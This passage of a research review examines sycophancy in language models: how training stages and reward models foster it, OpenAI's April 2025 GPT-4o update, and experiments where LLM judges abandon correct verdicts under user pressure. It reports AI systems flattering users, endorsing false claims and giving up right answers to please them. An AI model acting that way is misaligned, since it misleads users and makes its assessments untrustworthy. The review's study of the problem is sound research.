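After instruction tuning, all three models were less sycophantic than their base versions on SycEval but more sycophantic on the other two benchmarks. The increases on ELEPHANT were large and came mostly from the models comforting the user and avoiding direct advice. The base models already accepted the user's framing at a high rate, and that rate changed little.

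The table leaves out a stage of SmolLM3's training. Between the base model and instruction tuning, its developers put it through "mid-training" on a smaller and better-chosen mix of text. Its SycEval score was 24.5% after mid-training. Instruction tuning more than doubled that score, but it was still below the base model's. On the opinion questions, most of SmolLM3's increase happened during mid-training.

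Yang and colleagues conclude that preference optimisation is not the main cause of sycophancy. It raised the score in four of the nine rows, by 4.2 points on average, and the instruction-tuned models already scored at least 92% as high before it as they did afterwards. On the opinion questions, that percentage overstates the contribution of the earlier stages, because a model that ignored the user entirely would still score 50. Before its last two training stages, OLMo 3 had 85% of its final score but only 68% of its final excess over 50. Most of the remaining increase came from the last stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

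More advanced models, which had themselves gone through preference optimisation, wrote much of the text used to instruction-tune these three models. If people's liking for agreement shaped the models that wrote the text, its influence could reach a new model through instruction tuning without any preference data. Yang and colleagues acknowledge they can't rule this out.

### Do base models back down?

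The SycEval rows seem to conflict with Yao and colleagues' results. Both groups tested Llama 3.1 8B, the base model for Tülu 3. The base model abandoned 59.0% of its correct answers under pressure in one study, but 20% or fewer at every level of firmness in the other. Other researchers also disagree. Yao and colleagues cite Genadi and colleagues, who found that small base models gave up answers about half the time under a bare challenge, and Blank and colleagues, who found that the behaviour grows mainly during preference optimisation.

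One difference is in what the user says. Yao and colleagues' figure of 20% is for an objection with no argument or alternative answer, while SycEval's stronger objections argue for a wrong answer. A base model treats a detailed case for a wrong answer as one more claim in the text, and Yao and colleagues found that base models go along with such claims. When the user's reply in their study named an alternative, the Llama base model switched to it on about half of the questions it had first answered correctly, which is much closer to 59%.

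The studies also read the models' answers differently. Yao and colleagues look at the probabilities of a few option letters. Yang and colleagues let the models write freely, discarded responses that were wrong from the start or that went on to pose their own questions, and had another model judge the rest. Base models often go off topic, and one that moved away from its first answer may not have been responding to the user at all.

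In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) show that a model can often change its answer even when the user hasn't disagreed. They gave models short first-person accounts of something the narrator had done, such as putting peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy, and asked whether it was wrong or acceptable. They wrote the model's first verdict themselves so that every checkpoint started from the same answer, and they tested both verdicts on every account. The user then either disagreed or said only, "I have been looking at this particular question again this evening." After that neutral remark, OLMo 3 at the end of its first stage of pre-training abandoned the prewritten verdict 46% of the time.

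Huang and Cai measured 741 checkpoints from 30 model lineages, subtracting this random drift as Huang and Zhang did in their tests of finished models. In most lineages, the model already tended to change its answer in response to an opposing opinion before any assistant training. Later training raised this tendency in some lineages and lowered it in others. The rate of extra flips caused by an opposing opinion typically changed by 11 percentage points between the base model and the release.

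That conflicts with Yao and colleagues' account, though perhaps less than it seems. A model probably abandons a verdict more easily when a researcher planted it than when the model reached it itself, and it might have changed half of the planted verdicts anyway. Because there are only two possible verdicts, any objection to one also suggests the other. Yao and colleagues report that their base models changed their answers more often on a question set with two options. I expect a base model to keep an answer it knows and abandon one it was given, and both sets of results fit that. A direct test would give the same checkpoints their own answers in one run and planted answers in another.

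Huang and Cai also found a problem with before-and-after comparisons, because the "base model" may already have had some instruction tuning. In OLMo 3, the extra flips under an opposing opinion rose from 24 to 59 percentage points within 2,000 training steps, when the developers began mixing instruction data into the pre-training text. This was long before the stage labelled instruction tuning. Other lineages didn't follow this pattern. K2-Horizon already changed its answers under an opposing opinion at its earliest available checkpoint. In Apertus, the extra flips stayed low throughout pre-training, although its text also included instruction-style material, and rose from 10 to 27 points only when instruction tuning began.

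### What the training examples contain

If the same stage raises sycophancy in one model and lowers it in another, the examples that developers choose may matter more than the stage. In three models, Yang and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity that differs between agreeing and disagreeing answers. Strengthening or weakening this pattern could change how sycophantic the models were. They then measured how strongly each training dataset triggered it, and in all three models the four highest-scoring datasets came from instruction tuning. These datasets tended to involve personas, named people, and words like "glad" and "pleased". Instruction tuning also used between 7 and 43 times as many examples as preference optimisation. These results suggest that the instruction-tuning examples taught the models sycophancy, but a dataset can trigger a pattern without having taught it.

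Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested the effect of changing the training examples. They had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's replies in 1,617 real conversations to sound warmer, and told it to keep the meaning and facts the same. They then used the rewritten replies for supervised fine-tuning of five models already trained as assistants, including GPT-4o itself.

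The warmer models made more mistakes than the original models on questions about general knowledge, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. On plain questions, their error rate was 7.43 percentage points higher. The gap was 11 points when the user also stated a false belief ("What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London."), and 12.1 points when the user expressed feelings as well. Sadness widened the gap more than the other feelings tested.

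Ibrahim and colleagues then checked whether any retraining would have had the same effect. They trained three of the models on the same conversations, with the replies rewritten to be cold and direct. These models did about as well as the originals, and sometimes better. The warm models, apart from the smallest, kept their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so they hadn't simply become less capable.

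This is the best evidence that supervised training can cause sycophancy without an accompanying preference stage, because little except the style of the replies changed. Of the 11 extra points when users stated a false belief, about 7 also appeared when users stated no belief, so they reflect a general loss of accuracy. Only the remaining 4 or so look like siding with the user. The five models had already been through full assistant training, so the warm examples may have brought back sycophancy learnt in that earlier training. It is unknown whether the same examples would make a base model sycophantic.

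### What "instruction tuning causes sycophancy" can still mean

Base models already lean towards whatever answer the prompt suggests, before anyone trains them to please. Finished assistants do not generally change their answers more than base models do on facts they know, at least at 7 billion parameters and above and under ordinary pressure.

The evidence for the claim is stronger on opinions and personal advice. Flan-PaLM and the three models in the table all agreed with or comforted users more after instruction tuning than their base models did, and in most of them the increase came at that stage. Instruction tuning plausibly also teaches models to drop their own answer when someone merely objects, although the evidence for this comes mainly from the few base models Yao and colleagues tested.

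Training after the base stage also determines which questions a model will give way on. Huang and Cai compared assistants that different developers had built from the same Llama 3.1 base model. When a user disagreed about the peanut story, the chance that Hermes 3 would change its verdict rose from 12% to 94%, while the chance for Meta's own assistant rose from 49% to 60%. Huang and Cai also listed the 20% of questions on which Tülu 3 with 70 billion parameters was most easily swayed. A list made from the checkpoint saved after preference optimisation was 90% right, while one made from a different assistant with the same base was 50% right. Two models with similar average scores can therefore give way on different questions, so a test of one is a poor guide to the other.

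For ranking and grading, the tendency of base models to lean toward a user's stated opinion may matter most. A judge or reranker usually gets everything in a single prompt, so the opinion reaches it as a claim beside the question, and using a base model instead of an assistant wouldn't remove that influence. The assistant's larger margins also help less than they do in chat, because any change in the margin changes a pointwise reranker's score, even if the answer stays the same. For example, a document with a margin of 3.4 in favour of "yes" scores 0.97. If an opinion lowers the margin by 1.5, the score falls to 0.87. The model would still call the document relevant, but could now rank it below a dozen others.

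## Human preference data and reward models

A reward model only reads a conversation and scores the reply, so it offers the most direct test of whether a scorer prefers replies that agree with the user. Developers train reward models on people's choices between replies, and researchers can check those choices for the same preference.

### From choices to scores

Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, describe how labelled pairs of responses become a score. Developers take a language model and add a final layer that turns its internal state at the end of a response into a single number, the reward r. They then train this model on the labelled pairs, using the Bradley-Terry formula to turn a difference in reward into a probability:

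P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Training makes the labellers' choices as probable as possible under this formula. If labellers pick the agreeing response in 60 of 100 pairs that are otherwise alike, the best-fitting difference in reward is log(60/40), or about 0.41.

The formula uses only the differences between rewards, so adding 5 to every reward doesn't change its result. A reward model trained this way can't score replies too high overall, because its scale has no correct zero, but it can still score one reply above another for a bad reason.

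In reinforcement learning, developers have the assistant write responses, then train it to make the high-scoring ones more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Best-of-N sampling is a simpler use of the same scores, in which the assistant writes N responses and the developers keep the highest-scoring one.

### What people and reward models chose

Sharma and colleagues examined 15,000 pairs from an Anthropic dataset in which people had picked the more helpful of two replies. GPT-4 compared the replies on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, better written or closer to the user's beliefs. A logistic regression on these comparisons correctly predicted the human choice for 71.3% of unseen pairs, about the same as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

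Matching the user's "beliefs, biases, and preferences" was consistently among the best predictors of which reply people preferred, although an authoritative tone sometimes predicted it better. The effect was small, as no feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, other things equal. Truthful replies were also more likely to be preferred. Matching the user's preferences isn't always sycophantic, though. A reply that gives a vegetarian meat-free recipes does so, and people are right to prefer it.

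Sharma and colleagues then tested whether the reward model used to train Claude 2 favors agreement over truth. It scored different replies to a user who had stated one of 266 misconceptions, and it scored an agreeing reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. But the bare corrections were single sentences such as "That seems wrong to me." The agreeing replies were persuasive paragraphs from a model prompted to deceive, and another reward model had picked each one from 4,096 attempts. A reward model that favors detailed replies would make the same choice whatever the user believed.

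Many reward models penalize hedging. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models and found that opening a correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" lowered their accuracy by 22.6 points on average.

The comparison with corrections that explained the error is fairer. Claude 2's reward model usually scored these corrections above the agreeing replies, but on the hardest of eight groups of misconceptions it scored the agreeing reply higher 45% of the time. Sharma and colleagues measured difficulty by the probability Claude 2 assigned to each misconception, so the hardest group contains the claims a model was most likely to get wrong even when no user had asserted them. It also contains some debatable claims, such as "vegan diets can prevent chronic disease".

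Five crowd workers judged each of these pairs without looking anything up. They tended to prefer the correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. Because the workers were not the users who had stated the beliefs, their choices measure how well outsiders resist a persuasive falsehood and provide little evidence of how much people like hearing that they are right.

Selecting replies with Claude 2's reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. When Sharma and colleagues used it to pick the best of up to 32 responses from a version of Claude 1.3, the selected responses gave in to users' suggested answers less often than unselected ones. The selected responses improved further when the researchers began the conversation shown to the reward model with a request for truthfulness and the assistant's agreement. Claude 2's feedback became more biased towards what users liked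 during reinforcement learning, although some sycophancy was present before that stage.

Claude 2's reward model did worst when most of the candidate replies were deceptive. For the hardest misconceptions, the researchers sampled 4,096 replies from the model prompted to deceive. A perfect selector would have found a truthful reply for about 75% of these misconceptions, but the reward model picked one for about 25%.

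### How optimisation amplifies a small tilt

A preference of a few percentage points in the data can produce a much larger change in the assistant. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has this effect. A reward model can learn to prefer agreement only from labelled pairs in which one response agrees with the user's mistake and the other corrects it. If the Bradley-Terry formula fits the labellers' choices, agreement earns the higher average reward exactly when the average log-odds in those pairs favour it. A few pairs in which nearly everyone rejects the agreeing response can therefore cancel out many slight preferences for it.

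The next step is training the assistant. In the ideal case, the trained model's probability for each response is

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

where β is larger when developers let the model move further from its starting point. Suppose a model endorses a user's mistake 20% of the time, and every agreeing reply scores 0.41 more than every correction, as in the 60-to-40 example. The odds of agreeing start at 1 to 4. With β = 1, training multiplies them by about 1.5, and the model agrees 27% of the time. With β = 5 it multiplies them by about 7.6, and the model agrees 65% of the time. A model that started at 0.1% would stay below 1% even then, which fits the finding that current assistants rarely give way on easily checked facts.

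In practice, rewards vary among both agreeing replies and corrections. Under strong optimisation, a few agreeing replies with exceptionally high scores can make a model more sycophantic even if corrections score better on average.

Shapira and colleagues tested the account on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 agreeing replies and 64 corrections, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The corrections had the higher average reward on most prompts, but the agreeing replies did on roughly 30–40%. Best-of-N sampling strengthened whichever preference was already there, so as N grew, replies became more sycophantic on the 30–40% and less sycophantic on the others. The 30–40% may also include questions that the reward models would have got wrong even without the user's suggestion.

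Labellers may favour agreement because they find it kinder or because they share the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the reply, because that person's own belief is at stake. They didn't test this, but an incident at OpenAI the year before involved feedback from users on replies to their own prompts.

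### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

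The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of the replies they received. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, including fresher training data and changes to memory, had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In a shorter statement from the same week, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

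OpenAI did not catch the problem in its tests before the release. Its automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy among its release checks and released the model anyway. If users reward agreement, added sycophancy will look like an improvement in a trial that measures whether users like the new model.

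OpenAI's account fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture but is weak evidence for it, because OpenAI changed several things at once and published no figures on the effect of the thumbs data alone. The account also describes a reward signal that held sycophancy back, so training on rewards doesn't have to make a model more sycophantic.

### When the user suggests a wrong answer

Fein and colleagues first established which answer each reward model would choose without the user's opinion. They had the model score every option of a multiple-choice question as a possible reply, and kept the questions where the right option scored highest. They then added "I think the answer is", followed by a wrong option, to the user's message and counted how often that option now scored highest.

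The table gives this rate for the four question sets combined and for GSM8K-MC, a set of school mathematics problems. It also shows how often a model switched from a wrong answer to the right one on GSM8K-MC when the user suggested it. The "after" columns show the results of an attempted fix. All figures are percentages.

| Reward model | Gave up a right verdict, all sets | Gave up a right verdict, GSM8K-MC | The same, after the fix | Accepted a right suggestion, GSM8K-MC | The same, after the fix |
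|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7 | 25.2 | 22.3 | 35.3 | 26.9 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8 | 51.0 | 46.9 | 50.2 | 29.0 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1 | 59.6 | 42.2 | 69.1 | 24.7 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3 | 75.6 | 88.7 | 96.3 | 27.6 |
| DeBERTa (an older model) | 63.3 | 86.9 | 78.5 | 61.1 | 24.6 |

AllenAI-Llama-8B accepted nearly every right suggestion from the user and three-quarters of the wrong ones. Skywork-Llama-8B also builds on Llama 3.1 8B but gave up right verdicts about half as often overall, so the underlying model can't explain the difference. DeBERTa's 86.9% probably means less than it seems to, because many of the right verdicts it gave up must have been lucky guesses. In a separate test on the same kind of problem, it picked a correct solution over an incorrect one only 49.5% of the time.

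In these results, a user's suggestion changes which reply a reward model scores highest, even on questions the model got right without the suggestion. Fein and colleagues did not attribute the suggestion to anyone else or mention an option without endorsing it, so the results don't establish whether the change is deference to the user or comes partly from the option being named.

To correct this bias, Fein and colleagues looked for a direction in the reward model's internal states that represented agreement. They averaged the states for replies that agreed with the user's suggestion, subtracted the average for replies that disagreed, and removed the component along the resulting direction from every state before computing the reward. The same method worked well against the penalty for hedging and fairly well against length biases.

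The fix did not work well against agreement. On GSM8K-MC, the rate of abandoned verdicts fell by only 3 points for Skywork-Qwen-8B and rose by 13 for AllenAI-Llama-8B, although AllenAI-Llama-8B's rate on a set of general exam questions fell from 50.0% to 36.2%. The fix did more harm to useful agreement. After it was applied, all five models accepted right suggestions on the mathematics problems 25–29% of the time, about the same as guessing among four options. Fein and colleagues conclude that agreement with the user is entangled with signals that the reward model needs. That is plausible, since a reply that fits what the user said is often better.

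### Preference data with no visible sycophancy

Training examples that encourage sycophancy are hard to find, which makes cleaning the data a difficult alternative to altering the reward model. Min and colleagues altered 4.17% of the labels in a set of 15,000 pairs so that they favoured the more sycophantic reply. They then estimated how much each pair had contributed to the reward model's errors on 171 trusted examples. Given one altered and one unaltered pair, this method ranked the altered one as more suspect about 71% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The figure was 80% for labels altered to favour long replies.

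Some datasets may contain no sycophantic examples. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (August 2026), Blank, Ying and colleagues studied OLMo 3 7B, whose developers used direct preference optimisation, which has no separate reward model. They asked it 1,000 exam questions that it could answer correctly, then challenged each answer in 11 ways. It switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before preference optimisation and 32% afterwards.

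The developers labelled nearly half of the preference pairs without comparing the two responses. They marked every response from a large model, Qwen3-32B, as preferred and every response from a tiny one, Qwen3-0.6B, as rejected. The large model gave way to challenges 22.5 times as often as the tiny one. When Blank and colleagues trained OLMo 3 on these pairs alone, it gave way 35% of the time, compared with 0.6% when they swapped the labels.

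Little in the text of the pairs explains this. Only 11 of about 260,000 pairs involved a user correcting a fact, and the model didn't abandon a right answer in any of them. A language model judge found agreement with the user's stance in 5.93% of preferred responses and 6.41% of rejected ones. When just one response in a pair endorsed a false premise, that response was the preferred one only 10.6% of the time. Labellers who favoured agreement, as in Shapira and colleagues' account, would have produced the opposite pattern. Removing the 60,000 pairs that looked most responsible for the sycophancy didn't reduce it.

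Blank and colleagues trained 15 more models on responses from other pairs of large and small models. The more sycophantic the preferred model was relative to the rejected one, the more sycophantic the student became, and this ratio accounted for 76% of the variation between students. But larger models were usually more sycophantic, so the students may partly have been learning some other difference between large and small models' writing. Training on the preferred responses alone produced less than half of the increase in sycophancy.

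The finding helps explain why researchers disagree about whether preference optimisation makes models sycophantic. Tülu 3's developers built its preference pairs by having a GPT model choose among responses from many models, and Tülu 3 became slightly less sycophantic during preference optimisation. When Blank and colleagues regenerated the pairs with Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B, sycophancy more than doubled.

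 When Blank and colleagues regenerated its pairs with Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B, sycophancy more than doubled instead.

### From reward models to prompted judges

A reward model can favour a reply because the user suggested it, even when it would otherwise have picked the correct reply. A prompted judge could do the same, but the rates in the table are not estimates for any judge, even one built on the same Llama model, because they vary too much between reward models and a judge works differently from a reward model.

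A reward model usually receives only the conversation. A judge also receives grading instructions, which can include criteria, a reference answer or a warning to ignore the user's opinion. Claude 2's reward model selected better responses when given a request for truthfulness, even though it wasn't trained to follow grading instructions, so a judge might improve at least as much with such a request.

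Training an assistant against a biased reward model also does not necessarily make it a biased judge. The training rewards the assistant for writing replies that score well, which is a different task from choosing between two finished replies. A model could flatter its own users and still recognise the correct reply in someone else's conversation. Experiments on judges themselves are needed to test whether this happens.

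Whether sycophancy biases judges also matters for training, because developers now use prompted judges to label preference data. GPT-4.1 chose the preferred and rejected responses for nearly half of OLMo 3's preference pairs. Training on those pairs alone increased sycophancy less than half as much as training on the full dataset. However, the responses in those pairs came from a pool of 23 models, so the smaller increase may be due more to that variety than to GPT-4.1's judgement.

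## Experiments on models acting as judges

Of the early sycophancy tests, one by Sharma and colleagues is the closest to grading. They asked the five assistants from their other experiments to comment on solutions to mathematics problems, 300 short arguments and 400 poems. GPT-3.5 wrote the arguments, with instructions to hide a logical error in each. The researchers first gave each assistant the text alone, then repeated the request with an extra sentence, such as "I really like the argument", "I wrote the argument" or "I really dislike the argument". GPT-4 then judged whether the new comment was more positive than the original.

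The assistants were generally warmer about texts that the user liked or had written, and harsher about texts that the user disliked. In one case, the user's opinion also changed Claude 2's claims about physics. The argument it was judging correctly explained that the sun looks white from space because sunlight contains all the visible colours. When the user liked the argument, Claude 2 called it strong and its key premise accurate. When the user disliked it, Claude 2 called the premise flawed and denied that sunlight contains a true mix of visible wavelengths.

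This is good evidence that a requester's opinion can bias an assessment, but it doesn't show how much the bias would change a mark out of ten. Sharma and colleagues counted how often comments became warmer, not how much warmer, and a comment can become warmer without the mark changing. They also didn't test opinions attributed to someone other than the requester, so some of the effect may be suggestibility rather than sycophancy.

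### The same counterargument in conversation and in judging

Developers use assistants as judges even though the same assistants give in to users in conversation. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) tested whether models behave differently in the two roles. Eight models answered multiple-choice questions from five collections and explained their reasoning. For each model, the researchers picked questions that another model had answered differently. They aimed for the model's own answer to be right half the time, and whenever it was wrong, the other model's answer was right.

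They then presented the other model's full reasoning in two ways. In the conversation version, the user's next message gave the reasoning and asked the model to weigh it against the earlier analysis and choose a final answer. In the judging version, a new prompt showed both answers side by side, without saying who wrote them, and asked which was correct. The table shows how often, in percent, each model adopted the counterargument, first across all cases and then only where its own answer had been right.

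| Model | All cases, conversation | All cases, judging | Own answer right, conversation | Own answer right, judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 36.5 | 31.7 | 27.5 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.2 | 26.5 | 23.5 | 13.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 34.4 | 28.0 | 20.8 | 16.3 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 74.6 | 66.1 | 66.5 | 56.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 37.6 | 46.1 | 26.8 | 35.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.0 | 56.5 | 80.3 | 43.4 |
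| Llama 4 Maverick | 65.1 | 40.6 | 49.6 | 25.7 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 77.9 | 53.4 | 66.7 | 35.5 |
| Average | 56.1 | 43.6 | 45.2 | 31.1 |

On average, the models adopted the counterargument in 56.1% of cases in conversation and 43.6% as judges. Most of that difference comes from the three Llama models, whose rates fell by about 26 points. The average rate for the other five fell by about 4 points, though one of them, GPT-4o-mini, adopted the counterargument more often as a judge.

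The models were only slightly more accurate as judges than in conversation. Kim and Khashabi subtract the rate at which models adopted wrong counterarguments from the rate at which they adopted right ones. This net correction was 21.1 points in conversation and 24.6 in judging. The figures are close because the judges rejected more of both the right and the wrong counterarguments. Since the models started out right about half the time, the difference in final accuracy is about 2 points.

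Even that difference may come from the instructions rather than the role. In the conversation, the model was told to reply with only an answer letter, while as a judge it was told to analyse both lines of reasoning first. A model that can work through the arguments before choosing should catch more mistakes in either role.

The judging prompt also presented the two answers anonymously, with no sign of which one the requester preferred, whereas sending a counterargument in the conversation at least implied that the user disagreed. The experiment therefore doesn't test a judge who is told the user's view. Someone requesting a grade could easily state their view, and it might matter a great deal. In other versions of the conversation, the user gave the alternative answer without any reasoning. The model chose it in 24.1% of cases when the user neutrally asked for an assessment, 53.8% when the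 user wrote "Are you sure? I think the answer is C", and 84.5% when the user wrote "The answer should be C".

Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, used a similar contrast but treated the model's detached assessment as its real opinion. They took 200 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Seven models first evaluated "the narrator's actions" in response to five wordings of the request, and the researchers kept the majority verdict. Each model then received the same post as an ordinary message from a user, and GPT-4.1 labelled whether each response implied that the writer had done wrong.

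In one post, a juror recognised the defendant as someone he had disliked at college, kept quiet about it and pushed the other jurors to convict. A model asked to evaluate the narrator called this highly unethical and possibly illegal. When the post came from the user, the model called the experience surprising and intense, and noted that jurors should be impartial. Across the posts, models left out between 27.7% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 46.3% (Llama 3.3 70B) of their critical verdicts when replying to the user. The opposite change was rare (4.0% for Llama and none for Claude).

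Those percentages probably overstate the effect of talking to the person concerned. Only the detached prompt asked for an evaluation, and a model not asked for a verdict may leave it out for reasons other than pleasing the user. The experiment had no condition in which the user writes "I did this, please evaluate my actions".

A further comparison avoids this problem because the models replied to the user in both conditions. When the system prompt also mentioned that the user had been feeling lonely, the share of withheld criticism rose by 12.9 points on average. Mentioning joy raised it by 7.8 points, so some of the loneliness increase may come from mentioning any feeling. The effect of loneliness matters for grading because people often explain their circumstances when they submit work, such as saying that a rejection has upset them.

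### Asking whether a speaker is right

The text that a judge assesses may also include the person making the claim. *From Fact to Judgment* (Rabbani, Bozdag and Hakkani-Tür, 2025) paired each of 790 TruthfulQA questions with a right answer and a wrong one. One prompt turned the answer into a statement ("The correct answer to … is …") and asked whether it was correct. The other asked whether Speaker 2 was correct in a two-line conversation where Speaker 1 asked the question and Speaker 2 gave the answer.

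The table gives the percentage of answers that each model accepted as correct, along with its overall accuracy.

| Model | Right answer, as statement | Right answer, from speaker | Wrong answer, as statement | Wrong answer, from speaker | Accuracy, statements | Accuracy, speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.2 | 75.1 | 19.6 | 32.7 | 70.2 | 71.2 |
| Mistral Small 3 | 56.6 | 75.4 | 9.5 | 21.4 | 73.5 | 77.0 |
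| Gemma 3 12B | 73.6 | 84.4 | 24.1 | 35.6 | 74.8 | 74.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 35.0 | 37.0 | 20.3 | 22.2 | 57.4 | 57.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.3 | 25.7 | 16.5 | 14.4 | 57.4 | 55.6 |

GPT-4o-mini, Mistral and Gemma accepted more answers, both right and wrong, when they came from a speaker. Llama 3.1 8B rejected more answers, mainly right ones, and Llama 3.2 3B hardly changed. Rabbani and colleagues describe the first three models as sycophantic. However, the speaker isn't the person asking for the verdict, and nobody tells the model which verdict they want.

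The change is better described as leniency, and it wasn't always harmful. Half of the answers were right, so a balanced judge would accept about half. Mistral accepted 33% of the statements and 48% of the speakers' answers, and its accuracy rose by 3.5 points. GPT-4o-mini's acceptance rate rose from 40% to 54%. Only Gemma went from nearly balanced (49%) to clearly lenient (60%). *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly distinguishes sycophancy from "truth-bias", a default tendency to believe statements regardless of who makes them.

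The wording may also explain part of the change. "The correct answer to this question is Y" is a stronger claim than Y alone, because it implies that no other answer is correct. A strict model could reject the longer sentence and still accept a speaker who only says Y. Rabbani and colleagues could test this by having the speaker use the longer sentence.

A similar ambiguity affects the grading of mathematics. *The Yes-Bias in LLM Reasoning* (2026) introduces two benchmarks for sycophancy. In one, models grade solutions that include images, and in the other, they try to solve self-contradictory problems. On the self-contradictory problems, GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort behaved sycophantically 36.03% of the time. Excluding problems beyond its ability raised the figure to 70.24%.

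Those two figures measure problem-solving, so they don't estimate how often GPT-5.2 would pass a wrong solution. Someone who sets a problem implies it has an answer, so a model that works through an impossible one has accepted a flawed premise. A grader that passes a wrong solution may also have accepted a flawed premise, or it may have missed the error.

### Verdicts under pressure

In the experiments so far, the judge gave one verdict. Rabbani and colleagues also challenged each correct verdict with "The previous answer is incorrect. Reevaluate", without offering evidence. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 75.1% to 25.4% on correct speakers and from 67.3% to 24.8% on incorrect speakers. Gemma's accuracy fell less, from 84.4% to 55.8% on correct speakers and from 64.4% to 43.5% on incorrect speakers. Llama 3.2 3B accepted 37% of the correct speakers before the challenge and none after it.

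Accuracy could only fall in this test because the researchers challenged only correct verdicts. With just two options, the challenge also implied the opposite answer. Still, the results show that these small models rarely defended a correct verdict.

The models did not generally change their verdicts more often when judging a speaker than when judging a statement. GPT-4o-mini kept about a third of its correct verdicts on correct speakers but only a tenth of those on true statements. Llama 3.1 8B kept 61% of its correct verdicts on incorrect speakers and 14% of those on false statements.

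*Jagged Judges* (2026), from researchers at Meta, tested nine larger models, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro, under more kinds of pressure. The models judged whether texts were unsafe, toxic or written by AI, and whether replies to political questions hedged or refused. After each verdict, a user expressed mild doubt, gave a counterargument, cited an expert or claimed that three independent reviewers disagreed. The user always challenged the verdict, whether it was right or wrong. In a separate test, another language model read the conversation and wrote a new argument each time.

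The judges gave either a two-way verdict, such as safe or unsafe, or a score from 1 to 5. A score generally counted as changed only if it moved by at least two points. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that had changed after one challenge and after ten.

| Challenge | Two-way verdict, after one | Two-way verdict, after ten | Score, after one | Score, after ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild doubt | 14.0 | 26.7 | 0.5 | 12.3 |
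| Counterargument | 19.4 | 24.0 | 5.8 | 10.0 |
| Expert | 21.5 | 26.0 | 6.2 | 12.7 |
| Three reviewers | 32.3 | 43.5 | 22.0 | 39.6 |
| Persuader that adapts | 30.5 | 54.5 | 10.2 | 44.5 |

To measure how many verdicts would have changed without pressure, the researchers repeated the same prompt, added a meaningless string of characters or swapped the order of two arguments. The judges changed between 2% and 9% of their verdicts in these tests, so the pressure had a real effect on most models. A judge that is consistent without pressure can still change its verdicts easily under it. Claude 4.6 Opus changed the fewest verdicts of the nine models in the neutral tests, at 2%, but changed 44% under sustained pressure.

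The low rates for scores can hide a large drop in grades. If a user's doubt moved every 4 to a 3, none of the changes would count, although the average of those grades would fall by a whole point. *Jagged Judges* reports much higher rates for the adaptive persuader, between 62% and 91% depending on the task, but it uses a looser count. Three models took turns as the persuader, and a verdict counted as changed if any of them succeeded.

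Depending on the type of pressure, between 56% and 70% of the changes moved away from the correct label. The researchers conclude that a judge's sycophancy outweighs any accurate reassessment. Pressure did make the judges less accurate overall, but these percentages don't show that they responded to it blindly. If a judge is right about 70% of the items and changes its verdicts at random, 70% of the changes will be for the worse. A figure of 56% could mean that the judge was more willing to give up its wrong verdicts than its right ones. Checking this would require separate rates of change for initially right and initially wrong verdicts, as in Kim and Khashabi's table.

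The researchers also deliberately chose borderline items. Over ten turns, the four simple challenges changed 18–29% of two-way verdicts on these items, compared with 12–20% on an ordinary sample from one of the safety datasets. Verdicts were most likely to flip on items where the nine judges had disagreed before any pressure, which fits the earlier finding that an opinion has more effect on a model with a small margin.

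Reasoning may have helped judges keep their verdicts. The three judges that reasoned before answering (Grok 4.1 Reasoning and two Gemini 3 models) kept 79–81% of their verdicts on average, while the other six kept between 42% and 70%. Most of this comparison is between different companies' models, but Grok 4.1 kept only 65% without reasoning.

*Jagged Judges* acknowledges that most judges today give a single verdict and probably never face a challenge. Its results apply most directly to systems that allow appeals, such as a moderation service where users can contest the removal of their posts. They apply less well to a judge that reads the requester's opinion before giving its first verdict, because the timing of a claim made a large difference in chat.

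### Who the judge defers to

A biased judge may be siding with the person who requests the grade, an authority cited in the prompt, or the author of the answer. In Sharma and colleagues' sentence "I wrote the argument", the requester is also the author. In *Jagged Judges*, the user who expresses doubt is the requester, while the three reviewers are outside authorities. The user's doubt and the reviewers tended to change the verdict on different items (a correlation of 0.36), whereas the counterargument and the expert changed it on much the same ones (0.69). A judge that resists a doubtful user may therefore still give way to a claimed consensus.

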